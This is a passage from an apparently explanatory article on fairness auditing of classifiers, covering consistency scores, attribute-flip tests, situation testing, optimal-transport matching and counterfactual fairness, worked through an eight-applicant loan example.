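| 1 | 2, 5 | 0 | 0 | 5, 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
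| 2 | 5, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 6, 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5, 2 | 0 | 1 | 7, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7, 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 8, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 7 | 0 | 1 | 2, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 4, 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 7, 4 | 0 | 0 | 4, 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.50** | | **0.375** | **0.75** |

Applicant 3's nearest neighbours by income are applicants 5 and 2. The skill rule approves both and refuses applicant 3, so the gap is 1. The nearest neighbours by adjusted income are applicants 7 and 2. The rule refuses applicant 7 and approves applicant 2, so the gap falls to 0.5. Each rule scores higher when distance is measured by the variable it uses to make decisions. The income rule's consistency score of 1.00 therefore mostly reflects the choice to measure similarity by income.

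A classifier can have a perfect consistency score and still violate the Lipschitz condition by a large margin. The income rule scores 1.00 on income despite its eightfold violation for applicants 3 and 6, because each of them has two closer neighbours on their own side of the cut-off. The lottery from the previous section satisfies the condition for every pair but scores only 0.91, because its approval chances change slightly from each applicant to the next. The consistency score therefore can't replace checking the pairs directly.

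### Columns, units and categories

With more columns, the analyst has to decide which ones to use and how much weight to give each. AIF360's dataset metric uses every feature column without rescaling. Suppose the lender also records years of employment. If income is in dollars, a gap of 1,000 dollars outweighs a difference of 40 years at work, so employment has almost no effect on who counts as a neighbour. If income is in thousands of dollars, the same gap has the same weight as one year at work.

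The usual remedy is to standardise each column by dividing it by its standard deviation. This removes the units but also gives every column a similar influence, including columns that have little to do with repaying a loan.

Categories must be converted to numbers before a program can compute distances. If the analyst numbers occupations from 1 to 20, occupation 1 is close to occupation 2 and far from occupation 20 only because of the order of the list. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each occupation its own column of zeros and ones, so any two different occupations are equally far apart. But standardising those columns makes rare categories very influential. A column with a 1 for only 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so people in that category are about ten standard deviations from everyone else on that column.

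How the distance measure combines columns also affects which neighbours are chosen. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey, describes the original score as using Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences across columns. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Zemel and colleagues' definition of the score doesn't specify either. Suppose one candidate neighbour differs from an applicant by 3 in a single column, and another differs by 2 in each of two columns. The first is nearer by Manhattan distance (3 against 4), and the second by Euclidean distance (2.83 against 3).

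### Whether group membership affects the distance

The distance used to test a classifier may include the protected attribute even if the classifier does not use it. In the loan table, adding A to the distance as a 0/1 column does not change anyone's two nearest neighbours, because a difference of 1 is small compared with most income gaps.

Standardising changes this. The standard deviation is 0.5 for A and about 7.7 for income, so a difference in group counts as much as an income gap of 15.4 thousand. All eight applicants then have both of their nearest neighbours in their own group, so the score no longer compares the groups. A lender that approved everyone in group 1 and refused everyone in group 0 would score a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.375 when neighbours are chosen on income alone.

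Leaving A out is the safer default for that reason, but it isn't always right. The adjusted income uses A to put the two groups on one scale, and anyone who accepts the reasons for the adjustment needs A to compute it. What the analyst should avoid is including A by accident, as one more feature column. (Another option is to choose neighbours from each group separately, which turns the score into a form of matching.)

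Zhao and Ng also remove traces of the protected attribute from the other columns. They standardise the numerical features, one-hot encode the categories, compute the average row for each group, and remove the directions that these averages span. This can discard relevant information too. In the loan table, income is the only other column, so the procedure would remove it and leave all eight applicants at distance zero.

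### Choosing k

Different kinds of work use the default of five neighbours. *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how stakeholders negotiate over fairness metrics, used AIF360's five-neighbour score, and *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* also uses five.

With a small k, the score depends on a few people. With a large k, the "neighbours" may not be similar. In the loan table, k = 7 makes everyone else a neighbour, so the score depends only on how many people a rule approves. Both rules approve four of the eight people, so both score 3/7, or 0.43, whichever distance measure is used. Even k = 5 covers most of the loan table, although it would be a tiny fraction of the census table.

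Ties are a smaller problem, but they can make a result impossible to reproduce. With k = 3 and distance measured by income, applicants 8 and 3, with incomes of 36 and 52, tie for third-nearest neighbour of applicant 4, whose income is 44. The income rule's consistency score is 0.875 if the software picks applicant 8 and 0.83 if it picks applicant 3. Such ties are common in tables with rounded incomes and few columns, so the analyst should use a fixed tie-breaking rule and try several values of k.

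### Whether a person is their own neighbour

AIF360 searches for each person's neighbours in a table that includes that person. The nearest row is normally the person's own, at distance zero, so the default of five neighbours usually means the person and four others. Including the person's own prediction pulls the average towards it.

On the loan table with k = 2, counting each applicant as their own neighbour raises the skill rule's consistency score from 0.50 to 0.81 when distance is measured by income. When distance is measured by adjusted income, it raises the skill rule's score from 0.75 to 1.00 and the income rule's score from 0.375 to 0.75.

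If a person's k nearest neighbours include the person, the gap between their prediction and the neighbours' average is (k − 1)/k times what it would be using only the other k − 1. With k = 5, no one's gap can exceed 0.8, so a yes-or-no rule cannot score below 0.2. With k = 1, every model scores 1.00 unless the table contains duplicate rows.

The Python library fairdo, by contrast, requests k + 1 neighbours and drops the first, which is normally the person being scored. (If someone else has an identical row, fairdo may drop that duplicate instead and keep the person.) For the same people and the same yes-or-no decisions, a score of 0.60 from fairdo with four neighbours corresponds to 0.68 from AIF360 with five. Published scores from different libraries therefore can't be compared without checking how each library counts neighbours.

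### Decisions, scores and recorded outcomes

The consistency function in AIF360 computes the score from the dataset's label column. In the original data, these labels are past outcomes, so the score measures the consistency of those outcomes rather than of the model's predictions. To test the model, the analyst has to replace the labels with its predictions.

The analyst also has to choose between using decisions and using the scores behind them. With scores, the result can depend on the library. AIF360 takes the distance from a person's prediction to the mean of their neighbours' predictions, while fairdo takes the distance to each neighbour's prediction and averages those distances. The two calculations give the same result for yes-or-no decisions, because a person's neighbours can't have predictions both above and below theirs. With scores they can, and differences in opposite directions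 partly cancel in AIF360's calculation but not in fairdo's. The lottery's 0.91 becomes 0.90 with fairdo's calculation, but the difference can be much larger.

*Reproducibility study of FairAC* (2024) uses the name "consistency" for another formula, which has no k. This formula averages the differences between all pairs of people, weighting each difference by how similar the two people are.

### High scores that mean little

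A model that gives everyone the same prediction scores 1, since each person matches their neighbours. This includes the universal refusal that Fleisher objected to. Models that come close to a constant prediction also score well. Suppose a lender approves 5% of applicants at random. The chance that an applicant and a neighbour get different decisions is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the expected score is about 0.91, even though the decisions don't depend on their features. At a 50% approval rate, the same lender would score about 0.5.

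Choosing four of the eight loan applicants at random gives an expected score of 0.43 whichever distance is used, and an analyst can use this as a baseline. The skill rule's 0.50 on income is barely better, and the income rule's 0.375 on adjusted income is worse. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell what a high score means. On the Adult census table, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) found scores of about 1 for all the groups it compared, which leaves little room to distinguish one group's treatment from another's.

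Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman (2024) also warn in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* that consistency can mislead, but their measure, "prediction consistency", is different. They swap a person's recorded sex or age category and check whether the prediction changes, without using neighbours. *SenSeI* (2020) uses the term in the same way for race, gender and marital status.

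On the German credit data, a plain logistic regression had prediction consistency of 0.94 for sex, 0.92 for age and 0.88 for both together. Two models trained with an added fairness penalty scored between 0.89 and 0.96. In each case, at least one of the penalised models was statistically indistinguishable from the plain one. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues contrast these high scores with their own measure, the normalised fairness gain. This is the share of pairs of people with different true outcomes who receive the same prediction, minus that share when the penalty is off. The gains were only 0.027 and 0.019.

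The comparison is weaker than it looks because the similarity threshold covered all pairs. The gain is therefore not restricted to similar people, and a model with constant predictions would do very well. The penalised models did move towards constant predictions. Their false negative rates rose from 52% to about 75% and their false positive rates fell from 13% to about 5%, so they predicted the positive outcome less often whatever the borrower's true outcome. The experiment, on one dataset of 1,000 people, shows that a model with no fairness penalty can score highly on a test that swaps sex or age, but it is not direct evidence about the nearest-neighbour score.

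In *Beyond Consistency*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) criticise the nearest-neighbour score. According to *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, they worry that averaging hides what happens to individuals and that the result depends heavily on the metric. The loan table illustrates both problems. The skill rule's score of 0.50 on income would be the same if all eight applicants had a gap of 0.5, but two have no gap, four have a gap of 0.5, and applicants 3 and 6 have the largest gap possible.

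Waller and colleagues keep the gap for each person and summarise the gaps in other ways, with a Proportional Consistency Score and Balanced Conditioned Consistency. Zhao and Ng compute both with a threshold of 0.5, for 5, 10 and 15 neighbours. Whichever summary an auditor prefers, they can also list the people with the largest gaps, because the program has already computed every gap.

### A residual for each person

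Zhao and Ng build on the per-person gap. They use everyone within a distance τ, rather than a fixed number of neighbours, and give closer people more weight. A neighbour at distance d has a weight of exp(−γd²), where γ sets how fast weights fall. Each person's weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The residual is the difference between the person's prediction and this weighted average, and its absolute size is the person's unfairness score. In their main experiments, τ is 5 and γ is 0.001, which makes the average almost unweighted, because even a neighbour at the maximum distance has a weight of 0.975 before scaling, compared with 1 for an identical person.

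The Lipschitz condition limits the residual. Suppose any two people within τ of each other have predictions that differ by at most c times their distance. Because the weights add to 1, the residual is a weighted average of the differences between the person's prediction and each neighbour's. None of these differences exceeds cτ, so neither does the residual. For the loan lottery, c is 1/40 per thousand of income, so if τ is 5 thousand, nobody's residual can exceed 5/40 = 0.125.

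A large residual shows a local inconsistency, but a small one doesn't rule one out, because differences can cancel. Zhao and Ng give the example of a person with a prediction of 0.5 whose two neighbours have predictions of 0 and 1. The residual is 0, although each neighbour differs from the person by 0.5. With neighbours at 0.2 and 0.9, the residual is 0.05 and the average difference is 0.35. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the average absolute difference between neighbours, in which differences cannot cancel.

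#### People with nobody to compare

A fixed distance also leaves some people without neighbours. Zhao and Ng count each person as their own neighbour, so someone with nobody else within τ has a residual of zero. With τ at 5 thousand, this happens to applicants 1 and 8, whose nearest neighbours by income are 6 and 7 thousand away. Even if the lender refused only applicant 1, the highest earner, that applicant's residual would be zero.

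The k-nearest version would catch this, since applicant 1's two nearest neighbours both got the loan. But it always uses k neighbours, however far away they are. If the lender approved everyone with an income of at least 40, applicant 8 would be refused and have a gap of 1, because the two nearest neighbours, who earn 7 and 8 thousand more, would be approved. The refusal may be quite reasonable given that difference in income.

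Zhao and Ng advise reporting coverage, the share of people with at least one real neighbour, and repeating the summary for those people only. Coverage was 98.5% on Adult and 99.7% on COMPAS, the reoffending data. On a medical dataset of 481 patients, it was only 75% or 73%, depending on the type of model, so about a quarter of the people tested had a residual of zero only because they had no neighbours. Widening τ improves coverage but changes what the score measures. On Adult, raising τ from the 5th to the 25th percentile of distances between people reduced the share of people without a neighbour from 2.9% to 0.4% and increased the average residual from 0.15 to 0.22.

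#### Who else is in the table

A person's gap also depends on who else applied. Suppose a ninth applicant has an income of 49 and the income rule refuses them. With k = 2, they replace applicant 2 as one of applicant 3's nearest neighbours by income. Applicant 3's gap then goes from 0 to 0.5, even though applicant 3's income and decision are the same as before.

Zemel and colleagues searched for neighbours in the full dataset, to find the closest matches they could. Zhao and Ng searched only among the people held out for testing. For a lender that handles applications one at a time, they suggest a fixed reference population, which stops a person's score from changing with each day's applicants, although the choice of population still affects the result.

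#### Training on the residual

The residual can also serve as a training penalty. Zhao and Ng multiply the average squared residual by a weight that sets how much fairness counts, then add the result to the model's usual loss. The table gives some of their results on Adult. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on low earners, and a violation is a residual above 0.005.

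| Training method | Balanced accuracy | People with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual penalty | 0.737 | 18.1% |
| Older penalty on differences between pairs | 0.735 | 18.0% |
| Method from *SenSeI* | 0.710 | 19.4% |

The residual penalty did better than SenSeI's method at a similar violation rate, but performed about as well as the older pairwise penalty. The main experiments used a single random split of the data, so a 0.002 difference in accuracy between the two penalties is no reason to prefer either.

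Penalising the largest residuals more heavily reduced violations further but made predictions less accurate. In a salary prediction task with a tolerance of 0.05, switching from a penalty on the average residual to one that approximates the maximum cut the violation rate from 7.6% to 1.3% and raised the average prediction error from about 8,200 to 10,900.

Stronger penalties also raised the ordinary nearest-neighbour score, from 0.89 to 0.95 on Adult and from 0.88 to 0.99 on COMPAS. The average difference between neighbours' predicted probabilities fell by 25% on Adult and 68% on COMPAS, so cancellation alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the same pattern would appear if predictions were becoming nearly constant, so an auditor would need to check accuracy and the spread of predictions before calling the 0.99 a success.

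Zhao and Ng compared their per-person residuals, computed from probabilities, with Waller and colleagues' per-person gaps, computed from yes-or-no predictions. The correlation across people was modest on Adult and close to zero in many of the COMPAS runs. This may be the most important result for an individual complaint, because whether a person appears to be treated inconsistently can depend on which measure the auditor uses.

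## Changing the protected attribute, or finding a matched person

The consistency score compares people with their neighbours regardless of group, so it can't show what would have happened to an applicant had they belonged to the other group. Without a causal model, an analyst can fall back on changing the applicant's protected attribute and rerunning the classifier, or on matching the applicant with a real person in the other group.

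### The attribute flip

The analyst flips the protected attribute A in every row and reports the share of people whose decision changes. If the classifier produces scores, the analyst can also report the average change in score, which picks up effects too small to change a decision.

In the loan table, flipping the protected attribute changes 0 of 8 decisions under the income rule and 3 of 8 under the skill rule. Applicant 3, with an income of 52, goes from refused to approved because the skill rule no longer subtracts 10 thousand. Applicants 5 and 6, with incomes of 53 and 47, go from approved to refused because the rule now subtracts that amount. All three are approved only when placed in group 0, which the skill rule treats better at any given income.

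*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced Themis, a tool that automatically tests whether changing the protected attribute changes a program's output. Most software tests need someone to specify the correct output for each input, but Themis only checks whether two outputs match. It generates a random valid input, runs the software, tries every other value of the protected attribute, and counts the input if any of them changes the output. It stops when the margin of error for the share of inputs counted is small enough. If the true share were 11%, a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 3,800 random inputs.

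They tested 20 classifiers trained on the Adult census data or the German credit data, including 12 that earlier researchers designed to avoid discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree trained on Adult and meant to avoid discriminating by gender. Changing gender altered its output for 11.27% of inputs, although the rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. These figures imply that being a man helped for roughly 5.9% of inputs and hurt for 5.4%, or the reverse, so the effects almost cancelled out in the group rates. An auditor should therefore report how many decisions change in each direction.

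The same tree scored 77.2% when Themis could change gender, race and marital status together. Adding attributes can raise the score but never lower it, because an input counts if any combination of new values changes the output. The inputs are random combinations of valid values, so the percentages describe possible inputs, not the people in the census. Galhotra and colleagues define a separate "apparent" score for a chosen set of rows, which is the kind reported above for the eight applicants.

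### Why a classifier that ignores the attribute always passes

The income rule's result was certain in advance, because a classifier that does not use A has the same input before and after the flip and so returns the same output. A lender whose model fails the test can therefore delete the protected column, retrain, and score a perfect zero, even if the new model relies heavily on proxies for A.

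Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over the set of all possible inputs, the flip score is never smaller than the gap in approval rates between groups. In that set, every income is equally common in both groups. The inequality fails for real applicants, as on the loan table, where the income rule has an approval gap of 0.5 and a flip score of 0.

Flipping the value in the protected column can test a lender's claim that its model doesn't use that column, but the analyst has to know what the column contains. The German credit data combine sex and marital status in one column, so changing its value can change both.

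### Rows that describe nobody

When other columns depend on the protected attribute, a flipped row may describe a kind of person who is very rare. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) gives the example of changing an applicant's race but keeping their zip code in a segregated city. In the loan table, flipping applicant 1 creates a member of group 0 with an income of 62, but the highest income in that group is 53.

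This doesn't matter for a simple formula like the skill rule, which works the same way at any income. But a model fitted to data may behave erratically where it had few examples. A changed decision could then reflect poor extrapolation, and an unchanged one is weak evidence that the model treats real people alike.

### Situation testing

Matching avoids impossible rows by using real people. The simplest version compares each applicant with the nearest person in the other group, but one person's decision may be unusual. Situation testing compares several people from each group. It takes its name from a legal method in which investigators compare how an organisation treats pairs of people who are alike except for the protected attribute. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to tables of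 past decisions:

1. Choose the columns relevant to the decision and a distance over them, leaving out A and the decision itself. Their distance averages the differences across columns. A numerical difference counts as a fraction of the column's range, and two different categories are 1 apart.
2. For a person in the protected group, find the k nearest people in their own group and the k nearest in the other group.
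3. Subtract the share of refusals in the second set from the share in the first.
4. Flag the person if the difference is larger than a set tolerance, often zero, and is statistically significant.

An organisation can then train a model on the flags to find out which kinds of people it tends to treat worse. It can also correct the flagged decisions before using the data to train a new classifier.

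Suppose group 0 is the protected group and k = 2. Applicant 6 has an income of 47. The nearest members of group 0 are applicants 7 and 5, and the nearest members of group 1 are applicants 4 and 3. The income rule refuses one person in each pair, so the difference is 0. The skill rule refuses one of the two in group 0 and both in group 1, so the difference is −0.5, which means the rule favours people like applicant 6 over similar members of group 1.

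With more data, the analyst can add a confidence interval. If p₀ and p₁ are the two refusal shares, the lower 95% limit for the difference is

p₀ − p₁ − 1.645 × √((p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/k).

Suppose k = 30, and a lender refused 18 of the 30 neighbours in the protected group and 9 of the 30 in the other. The difference in refusal rates is 0.3, with a lower limit of about 0.10, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

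#### When the groups barely overlap

The same procedure gives a false alarm for applicant 5, whose income is 53. The income rule refuses the nearest two members of group 0, who earn 47 and 43, and approves the nearest two members of group 1, who earn 52 and 56. The difference is 1, the largest possible, although the rule uses only income and applicant 5 got the loan. It arises because the group 1 neighbours earn 9 thousand more on average than the group 0 neighbours.

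The confidence interval makes this worse. When one share is 1 and the other is 0, the term under the square root is zero, so the lower limit is also 1, which implies complete certainty from a sample of four people. An exact method for small samples would avoid that, but no interval of this kind accounts for bad matches.

A maximum distance rules out matches between people who are too different. With a limit of 5 thousand, applicant 5 has no match in their own group, and the analyst should report that no comparison was possible. The matches also depend on how distance is measured. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes how Lenders and Calders learn the distance weights from data.

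Even close matches don't necessarily show what group membership caused. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) lists three assumptions that estimates of this effect typically need. One person's group must not affect another's outcome. Among people with the same recorded features, group membership must be unrelated to how each person would fare in either group. And people with those features must exist in both groups, a condition that fails when overlap is poor.

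### Searching around an estimated counterfactual

Situation testing holds income fixed when it looks for similar people in the other group. If group membership affects income, the comparison treats the resulting difference in income as given. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) keep the neighbours from the person's own group, but look for neighbours in the other group around an estimate of what the person's features would have been in that group. In their example, a woman with a salary of 35,000 has a male counterfactual with a salary of 50,796. The test compares the decisions for women like her with those for men who earn around 50,796.

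The estimate requires a causal model. In the loan table, suppose the skill rule's assumption is right and applicant 6 would have earned 57 in group 1. The nearest member of group 1 is then applicant 2, followed by applicants 1 and 3, who tie. The income rule approves all three, so the difference for applicant 6 rises from 0 to 0.5. Under the skill rule, the difference is 0.5 if the program breaks the tie by picking applicant 1 and 0 if it picks applicant 3.

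Alvarez and Ruggieri compared the two methods with k = 15. The table shows how many people each method flagged.

| Data and protected group | People tested | Situation testing | Search around the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic loans, women | 1,712 | 55 | 288 |
| Law school admissions, non-white applicants | about 3,500 | 33 | 256 |
| Law school admissions, women | about 9,500 | 77 | 78 |
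| Law school admissions, non-white women | about 1,800 | 14 | 130 |

The loan classifier never reads gender, but the synthetic data include a penalty that lowers women's salaries and balances. For the women flagged only by the new method, the classifier refused 92% of their female neighbours, 99% of men with similar finances, and 5% of men near the counterfactual. The extra cases come entirely from comparing these women with better-off men. That comparison is right here because the test uses the same equations that generated the data. An auditor of a real bank would have to justify the equations they chose.

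The law school data describe real applicants, but Alvarez and Ruggieri invented the admissions rule, so the counts don't show how any law school behaved. The choice of method made a large difference for race and almost none for gender, which suggests that gender has little influence on grades and test scores in their causal model.

They also found that the test flagged only 8 non-white women both as women and as non-white applicants. When they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute, the test flagged the 130 in the table. They point out that EU law recognises only the first kind of claim, which treats sex and race as separate grounds.

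The choice of k changes what the test measures. On the loan data, raising k from 15 to 250 increased the number of flagged women from 288 to 534. As k approaches the size of the groups, the difference becomes the overall gap in refusal rates between them, and the result is no longer about an individual.

A person can also be flagged even if changing the protected attribute would not have changed their decision. In another version of the test, Alvarez and Ruggieri add the woman and her counterfactual to their respective sets of neighbours. This version flagged 420 women, of whom only 376 would have been approved instead of refused if they had been men. The other 44 would have received the same decision, so their flags are evidence about how the classifier treats women with similar finances.

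### Matching whole groups

In nearest-neighbour matching, several people can share a match. Applicants 6, 7 and 8 all have applicant 4 as their nearest member of group 1. Optimal transport instead chooses all the pairs together, using each person once and making the total difference within pairs as small as possible. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses this method to audit classifiers, measuring the difference between two people by their squared distance.

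On the loan table, this pairs applicants in order of income: 5 with 1, 6 with 2, 7 with 3, and 8 with 4. Applicant 7 earns 43 thousand and would be a closer match for applicant 4, who earns 44 thousand. But applicant 8 would then have to pair with applicant 3, who earns 16 thousand more. The squared gaps for those two pairs would add up to 257, compared with 145 when pairing by rank.

The method of comparison reverses the verdict on the two rules:

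| Comparison | Applicant 6's counterpart | Changed decisions, income rule | Changed decisions, skill rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute flip | Same row with A = 1, income 47 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Nearest person in the other group | Applicant 4, income 44 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Whole-group matching | Applicant 2, income 56 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The first two comparisons hold income roughly fixed. Whole-group matching pairs people whose incomes differ by 8 or 9 thousand, so it disregards nearly the whole income gap between the groups. The skill rule's adjustment does almost the same, which is why the rule passes.

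#### What the flipsets show

Black and colleagues define the flipset as the people whose decisions differ from their counterparts', and split it by the direction of the difference. With exact matching between groups of equal size, the two parts are the same size if and only if the classifier satisfies demographic parity. This is because everyone appears in exactly one pair, so any surplus of approvals in one group produces a surplus of flips in one direction.

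The flipsets can also reveal problems even when approval rates are equal. The lender in the first section that approves applicants 1, 2, 7 and 8 satisfies demographic parity, but its decisions differ within all four pairs, two in each direction. Black and colleagues found a similar pattern in a synthetic hiring example with a model trained to equalise hiring rates for men and women. The women it favoured over their male counterparts had much longer hair than the women it disfavoured.

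They also tested a model on Chicago police data about people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had made the model rely on drug arrests, which were correlated with race. Of the 3,683 black subjects it marked as high risk, 1,290 had white counterparts it marked as low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 black subjects marked as low risk had high-risk counterparts. Drug arrests were the feature that differed most between the 1,290 and their counterparts, so the test found the bias the researchers had planted.

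The imbalance is better evidence than the number of flips, because random error would not produce 1,290 flips one way and 4 the other. When Black and colleagues matched two samples from the same distribution, where a perfect match would give no flips, about 3% of the data still flipped in each direction. The 1,290 people are also about 3% of the black subjects. Their check used a deliberately erratic classifier, though, so it probably overstates the noise for the Chicago model.

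#### Unstable and forced matches

A person's own match is much less reliable than these totals. Black and colleagues kept one person fixed, drew a new sample of everyone else, and found that the person's exact match changed drastically. They therefore approximated the matching with a neural network that generates a counterpart for each person. The network is trained to make the counterparts resemble the other group as a whole while staying close to the originals. The generated counterparts were more stable than the exact matches, but they are not real people.

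Whole-group matching also has to reproduce the other group's overall distribution, even when the groups are very different. One Chicago test, limited to people whose recorded risk was high, included 5,335 black subjects of widely varying ages and 629 white subjects, all quite young. Some older black subjects were therefore matched with younger white subjects. The model gave great weight to youth, so it marked the younger white subjects as high risk and their older black matches as low risk. These flips reflect age and are not evidence of favourable treatment by race. Black and colleagues present the flipset as a starting point for investigation, which may show that a difference is well justified.

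### Papers that call these operations "counterfactual"

Several recent papers use "counterfactual" to mean changing the protected attribute or finding a matched person. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run a model on each person's row with A = 0 and again with A = 1, then use the average of the two scores as the prediction. They call their use of the term "purely operational", with no causal model behind it. The method changes each prediction by half the difference between the two scores, so it corrects only the direct effect of A.

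The averaged score is the same for any two people whose other features match. Its average is equal across groups if those features are unrelated to A, which is rarely true of real data. In nine experiments on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the method reduced the gap in favourable predictions by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original.

Arévalo and Oliva go further and claim that the method can only reduce existing disparities. The loan table is a counterexample. Under the skill rule, averaging gives applicants 3, 5 and 6 scores of 0.5 and leaves the others at 0 or 1. The average score is 0.625 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0, although the original rule approved half of each group. Their bound on the equalized odds gap also fails. It implies a gap of zero for any model that ignores A, but if all eight applicants would repay, the income rule approves 3/4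 of the repayers in one group and 1/4 in the other.

In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, Dong and Quan (2026) define an insurance pricing model as counterfactually fair if it sets the same price for two policyholders who are identical except in the sensitive feature. They train a neural network to meet this definition, which makes passing the attribute-flip test a requirement. They reject simply deleting sensitive columns, but any model that ignores the sensitive column satisfies their definition exactly. Meeting it therefore doesn't show that the price doesn't depend on proxies for the sensitive feature, or that a policyholder would have paid the same had they grown up in another group.

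Popoola and Sheppard use matching for credit decisions. Each person's "counterfactual" is a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome, such as good or bad credit, and is nearest to them on a list of financial features. The method discards matches beyond a set distance. Popoola and Sheppard explicitly do not claim causal validity. Their prediction flip rate is the share of people who receive a different decision from their match.

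The method also compares the reasons for the decisions given to a person and their match, measured by how much each feature contributed to the model's score. On the German credit data, an ordinary neural network gave about 68% of people the same decision as their match, but for reasons the method classed as different. Training the network to make the feature contributions similar for matched people reduced this share to 17%.

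Neither measure isolates the effect of group membership, because the two people can differ in any feature outside the financial list. For the Adult dataset, that list leaves out education and marital status. If a model approves a woman with a degree and refuses her male match without one, the degree may explain the different decisions. The choice of list also needs to be justified, since a feature such as income can count as financial merit and still reflect unequal pay.

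## Defining the same person with a different protected attribute

To estimate what applicant 6 would have earned in group 1, an analyst has to specify which features group membership affects, and by how much. A causal graph covers the first part. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows may not form a loop. One possible graph for the loan table is

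A → income ← skill.

Group membership (A) and skill both affect income, and neither affects the other. The descendants of A are the variables you reach by following arrows from A, so income is a descendant of A and skill is not. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Someone who believes that the two groups had different schooling would add an arrow from A to skill.

A structural causal model adds the amounts. Kusner and colleagues use the version developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It consists of observed variables, unobserved background factors U, and one equation for each observed variable, which computes it from its direct causes and the background factors. A probability distribution describes how the background factors vary from person to person. The skill rule's assumption about pay becomes

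income = skill + 10A,

where skill is a background factor and both quantities are in thousands. The equation works in one direction only. Changing someone's group changes their income, but a pay rise does not change their group, even though algebra would allow the terms to be rearranged.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. For applicant 6, who has A = 0 and an income of 47, they are:

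1. **Abduction.** Infer the background factors from the actual row. Since 47 = skill + 10 × 0, applicant 6 has a skill of 47.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with A = 1. Leave the skill of 47 and the income equation as they are.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on A. Income is now 47 + 10 × 1 = 57.

The counterfactual row is therefore A = 1 with an income of 57. The income rule refuses applicant 6 at 47 and approves them at 57, so its decision depends on their group. The skill rule subtracts 10 from 57, gets 47, and approves them, as it did before.

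The table shows the same calculation for everyone.

| Applicant | Actual A, income | Skill | Counterfactual A, income | Income rule, actual → counterfactual | Skill rule, actual → counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 62 | 52 | 0, 52 | approve → approve | approve → approve |
| 2 | 1, 56 | 46 | 0, 46 | approve → refuse | approve → approve |
| 3 | 1, 52 | 42 | 0, 42 | approve → refuse | refuse → refuse |
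| 4 | 1, 44 | 34 | 0, 34 | refuse → refuse | refuse → refuse |
| 5 | 0, 53 | 53 | 1, 63 | approve → approve | approve → approve |
| 6 | 0, 47 | 47 | 1, 57 | refuse → approve | approve → approve |
| 7 | 0, 43 | 43 | 1, 53 | refuse → approve | refuse → refuse |
| 8 | 0, 36 | 36 | 1, 46 | refuse → refuse | refuse → refuse |

The income rule changes 4 of 8 decisions and the skill rule changes none. In all four cases, the person gets the better decision as a member of group 1. The attribute flip led to the opposite conclusion.

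These results depend on the equation, and other equations would fit the same eight rows. In this model, one row is enough to determine a person's skill exactly, but in most models abduction gives a probability distribution over the background factors instead of a single value.

### The definition in symbols

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected attribute a,

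P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The subscript A←a′ stands for the action step, which sets A to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual row, because that row is the evidence about their background factors. In words, given everything recorded about this person, their prediction has the same distribution whether A keeps its actual value or takes another one.

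The definition compares distributions, so a lender who tosses a fair coin for each applicant passes, even if a separate toss in the counterfactual world would have come out differently. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the actual and counterfactual predictions must be equal with probability 1, but preferred the weaker one. The two versions agree when the background factors and features fully determine the prediction, as in both loan rules.

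An attribute flip changes only A, so it would leave applicant 6's income at 47, whereas this test uses 57. The two use the same row only when A affects none of the features that the classifier uses.

Comparing two people with the same recorded features can also give a different answer from changing one person's group. Suppose applicant 3, from group 1, and a new applicant, from group 0, both have an income of 52. Under the model, applicant 3 has a skill of 42 and the new applicant has a skill of 52. The skill rule would make the same decision about each of them if their group changed, but it refuses applicant 3 and approves the new applicant, which looks like unequal treatment of matched people. The income rule looks fair because it approves both, but it would refuse applicant 3 in group 0.

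Equal averages are not enough either. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes a predictor that favours half the population only if they belong to group A, and the remaining half only if they belong to group B. Half the population would get the favourable prediction if everyone were moved to A, and half would if everyone were moved to B, so the average effect of group membership is zero. Yet changing any one person's group would reverse their prediction.

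### Why functions of non-descendants are fair

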